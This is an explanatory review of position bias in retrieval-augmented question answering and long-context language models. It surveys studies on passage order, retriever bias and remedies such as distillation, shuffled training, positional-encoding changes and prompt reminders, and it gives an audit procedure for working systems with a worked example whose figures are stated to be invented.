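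Order can matter even when every passage is useful. *Rank4Gen* (2026) gave several readers the relevant passages from the top five results in every possible order and reports that performance varied substantially. But five passages have 120 possible orders, so some will look much better than others by chance. *ReFilter* (2026) reports that a standard pipeline lost accuracy when its retrieved passages were in random order. It also reports that, in the pipeline with BGE and a reranker, Qwen did 2.5 points better with random order than with ranked order. The best order seems to depend on the reader and the prompt.

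### Answers that the retriever misses

Position bias can also arise in the retriever, where position means the answer's place within a passage or document, not the passage's place in the prompt. A dense retriever, such as BGE, turns each passage into a list of numbers called an embedding and compares it with the embedding of the question. If the passage's embedding mostly reflects its opening, the retriever may miss an answer near the end.

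*Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) tested position bias in retrievers by moving a single evidence sentence to different places in a document. Retrievers gave the document a lower score when the sentence was no longer at the beginning. A version of Contriever, the retriever that supplied the distractors for the 2023 test, showed one of the strongest effects. *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) found that dense retrievers and related models that compare individual tokens performed an average of 15.6% worse when the relevant information came later. BM25 and rerankers were more robust. But a reranker scores only the passages that the first search returns, so it can't recover one that the retriever missed.

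Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, showed that training data can determine the direction of this bias. They trained eight models on four sets of about 41,000 examples each. In three of the sets, the answers were all in the first, middle or last third of the document, respectively, and in the fourth they were divided evenly among the thirds. All eight models became best at finding answers in the part of the document that their training had emphasized.

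To see how this affected answers, they connected four versions of one retriever to the same reader, Qwen3-8B, and asked about 12,000 questions. The table gives results with five retrieved passages, by where the answer started in its passage (in percent):

| Answers in the retriever's training data | Recall, first 100 characters | Recall, after 500 | Token F1, first 100 characters | Token F1, after 500 |
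|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the start | 75.3 | 46.5 | 64.9 | 43.2 |
| In the middle | 63.8 | 57.9 | 58.5 | 50.9 |
| Near the end | 49.7 | 79.2 | 49.3 | 64.4 |
| Evenly divided | 73.0 | 72.3 | 63.5 | 60.1 |

Yu and colleagues measured position sensitivity as one minus the ratio of the worst score to the best across six ranges of answer positions. For token F1, sensitivity was 0.055 with the evenly trained retriever and 0.335 with the most sensitive of the other retrievers, a reduction of 84%. With only one retrieved passage, the reduction was 77%. Only the retriever changed, so differences in reading can't explain these reductions. When the retriever missed the gold passage, the reader scored lower than it did on the same questions with no passages, apparently because it declined to answer.

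These reductions are relative to retrievers that the researchers had deliberately biased, so an ordinary retriever would probably gain less. Training on evenly spread answers also worsens ranking when answers tend to come early. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset where most evidence is near the start, retrievers trained this way had an average ranking score of 0.357, compared with 0.491 for those trained on early answers. A team should check where answers appear in its own documents before choosing a retriever for its lack of position bias.

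Common benchmarks can hide position bias. Boytsov, Akinpelu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Performance of Long-Document Ranking Models through Comprehensive Evaluation and Leaderboarding*, estimated that 86% of relevant passages in MS MARCO, a widely used collection of web pages, start within the first 477 tokens. On standard test collections, models that read long documents did at most 5% better on average than the same models reading only the first 512 tokens.

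They therefore built MS MARCO FarRelevant, in which each document has exactly one relevant passage that never starts in the first 512 tokens. The score is the average of one divided by the rank of the right document, so 1 is perfect. The initial search scored 0.207, and putting its top 100 results in random order scored 0.052. When JINA, a model that can read long documents, reranked those 100 results, it scored 0.069, much worse than leaving them in their original order. A simpler method that scored each part of a document separately and kept the highest score reached 0.297.

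Longformer, another model for long documents, improved from 0.233 to 0.399 after training on FarRelevant examples, so at least some models can learn to find late passages. But the published version of the study, *Positional Bias in Long-Document Ranking* (2025), reports that removing the bias from training data had only limited success. Each FarRelevant document is a collection of separate passages, which may make it harder to rank than an ordinary web page.

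Rerankers that compare many candidates in one prompt can also be sensitive to the candidates' order. *Decision Models as Rerankers* (2026) tested one such model with candidates in their original search order and in random order. Random order lowered its ranking score from 0.802 to 0.753 on a set of scientific claims, but only from 0.336 to 0.334 on a set of biology questions. The original order contains information about relevance, so losing that information may explain part of any drop.

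### An audit for a working system

A team can measure these effects in its own system as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of queries from the logs and write a reference answer for each. Keep only those that the document collection can answer. For each query, save the retrieved passages, their ranks, the exact prompt and the response.
2. Label every retrieved passage according to whether it contains the answer, and record where in the passage the answer starts. If a question needs several facts, record which ones each passage contains. A language model can do the first pass, but a person should check a sample. If no retrieved passage has the answer, find one by hand.
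3. Keep the passages fixed and run the same queries in ranked, reversed and random order. Run the ranked order twice to see how many answers change without any change in the prompt.
4. Run each query with only its gold passages.
5. Compare the results query by query, separating the queries for which the retriever found the answer from the others.

The gold-only run makes it possible to split the loss:

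- retrieval loss = correct answers with gold only − correct answers in normal use, for queries where the retriever missed the answer
- reading loss = the same difference for queries where the retriever found it

The comparison is also worth repeating with a second prompt. *Which Reranking Conclusions Survive the Answer Interface?* (2026) does this when comparing BM25 with a reranker, keeping the retrieved passages fixed and changing only how the prompt asks for the answer. If reversed order does better with only one wording, the team has learned more about that wording than about passage order.

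### A worked example

The following figures are invented. A team tests 400 queries with ten passages each, and its system normally uses ranked order. The table shows the number of correct answers:

| Queries | Number | Gold only | Ranked | Reversed | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer retrieved | 320 | 288 | 248 | 260 | 252 |
| Answer not retrieved | 80 | 68 | 12 | 11 | 12 |
| All | 400 | 356 | 260 | 271 | 264 |

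The system answers 260 queries correctly, 96 fewer than with gold passages alone. Retrieval accounts for 56 of the 96 (68 minus 12) and reading for 40 (288 minus 248). Reversing the order gains only 11 correct answers, so most of the loss has other causes.

Suppose that 29 answers are right only in reversed order and 18 only in ranked order. The gain from reversing is 2.75 points, with a 95% interval from −0.6 to 6.1, so it could be due to chance. At this flip rate, the team would need about 1,200 queries to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of that size. Reversing the passages takes almost no extra work, so a second test on new queries may be worthwhile.

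Next, the team divides the 320 queries by the rank of the gold passage:

| Gold passages | Queries | Correct, ranked | Correct, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, ranked 1–3 | 130 | 100 (77%) | 111 (85%) |
| One, ranked 4–7 | 40 | 26 (65%) | 26 (65%) |
| One, ranked 8–10 | 20 | 13 (65%) | 10 (50%) |
| Several | 130 | 109 (84%) | 113 (87%) |

The logs contain only the ranked results, which look like primacy because accuracy is 77% when the gold passage is near the start and 65% when it is near the end. But when the order of passages is changed for the same queries, both those with a top-ranked gold passage and those with a low-ranked one do better with it near the end. The ranked results look like primacy because queries with low-ranked gold passages are harder. There are only 20 of these harder queries, so the 15-point difference in the third row is weak evidence by itself.

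Reversing the list also moves the distractors, so this comparison shows the effect of the whole order, not of the gold passage's position alone.

Finally, the team checks the retriever. It found the answer for 176 of 200 queries (88%) when the answer was in the first third of its passage, but for 69 of 100 when it was in the last third. Questions with late answers may be harder, so the team splits the documents at different points to put those same answers early in their passages, then searches again. If recall for those 100 queries rose to 88%, the retriever would find 19 more answers. The system currently responds correctly to 77.5% of queries when the answer is in the prompt and 15% when it isn't, so finding those 19 would add about 12 correct responses, roughly as many as the team might gain by reversing the order.

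## Testing whether a remedy flattens the curve

A remedy can flatten a position curve without helping anyone. Suppose a developer tries two remedies on a model that reads twenty documents, with these invented results (accuracy in percent):

| | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Mean | Worst | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | 60 | 55 | 60 | 68 | 62.6 | 55 | 15 |
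| Remedy A | 56 | 55 | 55 | 55 | 56 | 55.4 | 55 | 1 |
| Remedy B | 70 | 66 | 64 | 66 | 69 | 67.0 | 64 | 6 |

A good remedy raises accuracy at the worst position without lowering it at the best one. Remedy A makes the curve almost flat, but only by lowering accuracy at the two ends. Remedy B leaves a larger gap between the best and worst positions, but it raises accuracy everywhere except the first position, where accuracy is unchanged.

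The tester should use the same questions and the same prompt before and after applying the remedy, and should include questions that were not used to design it. Ma and colleagues made all their choices on 452 questions, then ran a single final test on 735 others. A remedy tuned on twenty documents from one retriever may work only in that setting, so the test also needs other distractors and prompt lengths, including short prompts that the remedy could harm.

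Chance lowers the worst of several scores, just as it inflates the gap between the best and worst scores. With 735 questions and a true accuracy of 60% at all five positions, the lowest of five independent scores would average about 58%. Worst-position accuracy may therefore slightly understate the benefit of a remedy that works.

The same standards apply to reordering passages, repeating the question, correcting attention and using fewer documents.

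### Teaching weak positions from strong ones

*Position Bias Mitigates Position Bias* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model's answers with the gold document in good and bad positions often diverge at a single token. In one example, about the first orca in captivity, the model named Wanda when the gold document was in any of the first four positions and Moby Doll when it was in any of the other sixteen. When the researchers corrected a wrong token by hand, the model could finish the answer correctly.

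Their method, Pos2Distill, works like this:

1. The original model answers each question with the gold document first.
2. The researchers move the gold document to several randomly chosen positions.
3. At each of these positions, they train the model to match the probabilities that the original model gave to possible next tokens throughout its first answer.
4. They give more weight to positions where the probabilities differ most, and add a penalty for drifting away from the original behaviour in first place.

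For document questions, they trained on 300 questions with the gold document in four positions. The table shows what each part of the method contributed for Qwen1.5-7B with twenty documents (accuracy in percent):

| Training | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.6 | 57.3 | 56.9 | 57.3 | 60.9 | 61.2 |
| Copying the text of the first answer | 61.7 | 58.7 | 58.9 | 59.9 | 61.9 | 60.2 |
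| Matching the probabilities | 61.7 | 64.3 | 65.6 | 66.4 | 67.6 | 65.1 |
| With extra weight on difficult positions | 64.5 | 66.5 | 67.8 | 67.3 | 67.4 | 66.7 |
| With the penalty for first place | 69.9 | 67.3 | 68.1 | 69.1 | 67.5 | 68.4 |

Copying the text is a real example of remedy A. It cut the accuracy gap between the best and worst positions from 16.7 points to 3.2, but mostly by lowering accuracy when the gold document came first, and mean accuracy fell. The full method raised the lowest accuracy by 10.4 points and lowered accuracy in the first position by 3.7 points. That tradeoff is worthwhile unless the retriever nearly always ranks the gold document first.

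With Qwen2.5-32B and 30 documents, the worst score rose from 64.3% to 67.7% and the best hardly changed (71.3% to 71.5%). For Mistral-7B, trained with 20 documents and tested with 50, the mean score rose from 63.1% to 67.2% and the gap fell from 17.8 points to 3.0. Wang and colleagues also tested this model with 70 and 80 documents, but the published scores for the two lengths are identical at every position, so one set is probably a copying error. Wang and colleagues scored responses by whether they included the answer, so a change in response length could account for some of the gains.

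### Shuffling the training documents

Ma and colleagues also train a model on its own answers, but they take those answers from prompts that contain only the gold document. The model then learns to give the same answers when the gold document is placed at random among nineteen randomly ordered distractors.

The shuffling matters because a retriever puts the distractors that look most like answers first. If the training prompts keep that order, a promising document near the start is more likely to be a distractor than an equally promising one near the end. The model can then improve its training score by giving early documents less weight.

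To test this, Ma and colleagues trained Vicuna in several ways, each time adjusting a small set of added weights. The table gives accuracy on the 452 development questions, in percent:

| Training | First | Middle three | Last | Mean | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8 | 52.3 | 63.5 | 56.6 | 51.3 |
| Correct answers, retriever's order | 53.3 | 65.4 | 67.5 | 63.4 | 53.3 |
| Correct answers, shuffled | 62.2 | 65.2 | 65.3 | 64.6 | 62.2 |
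| Correct answers and attention to the gold document | 46.7 | 66.6 | 70.6 | 63.4 | 46.7 |
| Pos2Distill | 60.4 | 54.3 | 63.7 | 57.4 | 52.7 |
| CORD (consistent answers across orders) | 52.9 | 66.5 | 69.7 | 64.4 | 52.9 |
| The researchers' own method | 58.4 | 64.7 | 73.9 | 65.3 | 58.4 |

Training the model to attend to the gold document raised the mean by 6.8 points but lowered the worst score by 4.6, because the U-shaped curve became a slope. The mean alone would not have shown this drop.

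Shuffling seems to matter more than where the target answers come from. Once the documents were shuffled, ordinary training on correct answers had the highest worst score, though its differences from the researchers' own method could be due to chance. Their method has the advantage of requiring only knowledge of which document holds the answer, not the answer itself. It also did less damage on other tasks. It lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on LongBench, a set of 16 long-text tasks, by 1.5 points, about a third of the loss from training on correct answers.

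On the 735 held-out questions, their method raised Vicuna's worst-position accuracy from 46.7% to 55.1%. Accuracy at the first position fell by 2.9 points, which could be chance. The method improved both mean and worst-position accuracy on six models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. It also improved key-value retrieval, which was not in the training data.

Pos2Distill did much worse in Ma and colleagues' test than in the paper that introduced it. They used a different model and scoring rule, trained only the small set of added weights, and sampled one position per question instead of four. Any of these changes could explain the difference. Researchers also tend to tune their own method more carefully than a rival's, so the result is weak evidence against Pos2Distill.

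### Further pre-training on long texts

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training*, followed a much larger model, the 80-billion-parameter Hunyuan-A13B, as training on another 200 billion tokens extended its context window from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens. Most of the added training tokens came from documents longer than 32,000 tokens.

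They planted a sentence about San Francisco at different depths and measured perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model is about each token of the right answer. A perplexity of 1 means the model is certain, and 2 means it is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. In inputs of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, perplexity was especially high when the sentence was between 30% and 80% of the way through. Perplexity in that range fell substantially as training continued.

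Accuracy on the ordinary needle test stayed at 100% after 50 billion training tokens, while perplexity kept improving until about 150 billion. Perplexity can reveal progress that an easy accuracy test misses. But a model that is more certain about one planted sentence doesn't necessarily answer more questions correctly when the gold document is in the middle. Accuracy on RULER's questions, averaged over positions, rose from 68.7% to 79.4% after 100 billion tokens.

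Liang and colleagues compared the model only with its own earlier versions. Some inputs were longer than its original context window, so part of the improvement may come from learning to process inputs that long at all. A model given the same amount of extra training on short texts would be a useful control.

### Changing the position numbers

Many models encode each token's position as a set of rotations. A researcher can change the position numbers that determine these rotations without retraining the model or moving any text.

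Zehle and Aßenmacher (2026), in *Can Calibration of Positional Encodings Enhance Long Context Utilization?*, first checked whether newer models still had a position bias. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-14B with 20, 50 and 100 passages (about 3,000 to 16,000 tokens) and found a bias in both, though in different forms. Both models date from 2024, so the bias persisted beyond the models of 2023, but these tests don't show whether the strongest current models have it.

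One of their remedies adds 10,000 to the position number of every token after the first half of the passages. No passage then has a position number near the middle of the range. These are the results with 100 passages, judged by another language model (accuracy in percent):

| Model and position numbers | Start | 20% | Middle | 80% | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 27.5 | 31.5 | 33.4 | 34.3 | 44.5 |
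| Llama, with the gap | 50.1 | 50.7 | 50.9 | 50.1 | 52.1 |
| Qwen, original | 56.9 | 50.9 | 53.1 | 51.9 | 56.6 |
| Qwen, with the gap | 54.4 | 51.4 | 51.9 | 52.3 | 55.1 |

For Llama, the remedy raised accuracy at every position, including the end. The last passage was already far from the middle, and its distance from the question did not change, so avoiding the middle can't fully explain the improvement.

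For Qwen, the gap between the best and worst positions shrank mainly because performance fell at the ends of the context. When the researchers scored the same test by answer inclusion, the remedy increased Qwen's primacy from 7.3 points to 11.8. The remedy's apparent success on Qwen therefore depends on the scoring rule.

The pattern reversed on questions that required two facts. With 8,000 tokens of distracting text, the remedy raised Qwen's accuracy from 25.3% to 38.3% but lowered Llama's from 12.5% to 10.8%. Another of their remedies, which spreads the middle passages further apart, cut Qwen's accuracy from 68.1% to 54.8% with no distracting text. Zehle and Aßenmacher did not tune their settings, and they compared the remedies only with each other and the unmodified models.

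Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead scale positions by a different factor in each layer. In *Mitigating Position Bias in Transformers via Layer-Specific Positional Embedding Scaling*, they report a gain of up to 11.2% on key-value retrieval.

*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* compared several encoding remedies on the same prompts, using four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and inputs of 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. Ms-PoE, which rescales positions differently in each attention head, lowered average accuracy on all four models, by 5.2 to 16.2 points. STRING, which reuses position numbers that were common in training, raised average accuracy on three. The paper's own method, QGPM, reduces the distance between the question and sentences that seem relevant to it. QGPM raised average accuracy on all four models, by 2.4 to 8.9 points.

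QGPM's gains came mostly from tasks that require finding planted text. On ordinary question answering, the average change ranged from −0.4 to +2.6 points. The comparison also favoured QGPM somewhat, because the researchers chose its settings for each model and dataset but ran the other methods with their defaults. They report accuracy by input length rather than by position, so the results don't show whether any curve became flatter.

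### Reciting the evidence

Du and colleagues tested a remedy that needs no access to the model's internals. They asked the model to recite the relevant evidence from a long prompt, then gave it a new prompt with only the recited evidence and the question.

They tested this with GPT-4o on two RULER question-answering tasks at lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. The largest gain was 4.0 points (from 68.4% to 72.4%), at 32,000 tokens on questions that needed several documents. On single-document questions, the gain was 1.8 points at 4,000 tokens and zero at 128,000. If shortening the prompt were the only benefit, the gain should have grown with length.

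Mistral-7B improved much more on school mathematics problems. With 26,250 tokens of essays between the evidence and the question, accuracy rose from 35.5% to 66.7%. It also rose from 70.6% to 76.2% when there were no essays to remove, so the extra step probably helps in some other way too. Most of the gain with long inputs still seems to come from removing the essays.

None of this shows a flatter position curve. The model must find the evidence in the full prompt before it can recite it, so position bias could move from the answering step to the recitation step. Du and colleagues note that the method needs accurate retrieval, and that retrieval failures made open models do worse on RULER than when they answered directly. A tester should record how often the recited text contains the answer at each position.

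### Repeating the instructions

An earlier prompting remedy does have results by position. Agrawal, Gao and Gajek (2024), in *Can't Remember Details in Long Documents?*, inserted a reminder of the task and question every 10,000 tokens. In the full method, called R&R, the model first uses these reminders to pick up to five relevant pages, then answers from those pages alone. These are GPT-4 Turbo's scores on questions from Google searches, with 80,000 tokens of text (accuracy in percent, by the gold document's distance from the start in thousands of tokens):

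| Prompt | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56 | 36 | 38 | 42 | 46 | 48 | 48 | 52 | 74 |
| With reminders | 54 | 38 | 52 | 58 | 60 | 62 | 60 | 64 | 74 |
| R&R | 62 | 62 | 60 | 58 | 66 | 68 | 64 | 68 | 66 |

Reminders alone raised the mean by about 9 points but the worst score by only 2. R&R raised the worst score from 36% to 58%, while accuracy at the end fell from 74% to 66%. Each score comes from 50 questions, so one answer changes it by 2 points. The gain in the worst score is much too large to be noise, but the drop at the end could be noise. On the same questions, R&R raised Claude 2.1's mean only from 44.4% to 44.9%.

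The test also favored the remedy. The researchers placed gold documents at multiples of 10,000 tokens, so a reminder every 10,000 tokens always fell close to one. They acknowledge that this probably explains why an interval of 10,000 worked better than 5,000 or 20,000. Placing gold documents at irregular positions would give a fairer estimate.

To find out why reminders help, the researchers put a single reminder just before the gold document in a 40,000-token text. Accuracy was 70.4%, compared with 63.2% for regular reminders. They took this as evidence that being close to the instructions matters, but the reminder also marked where the answer was. Testing a neutral marker in the same place would separate these explanations.

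### Comparisons between kinds of remedy

Wang and colleagues compared Pos2Distill with four methods that change position encodings or attention, using a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and ten documents. Pos2Distill raised the mean from 65.1% to 68.2% and the worst score from 62.7% to 67.3%. PEAR, which reweights attention, raised the mean to 66.8% but left the worst score unchanged. Ms-PoE slightly lowered both.

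Ms-PoE also did little in Ma and colleagues' test, where Vicuna's accuracy with ten documents went from 60.9% to 61.3%. All three groups that tested it were promoting their own methods, but they used different models and material, so their agreement is fairly good evidence that Ms-PoE is not worth adopting for document questions.

None of these studies tests reciting or regular reminders alongside a trained or encoding remedy. Such a test should also measure the compute used for each answer. Reciting and R&R need a second call to the model, and QGPM processes much of the prompt twice. Pos2Distill needs training once but adds no step when the model answers.
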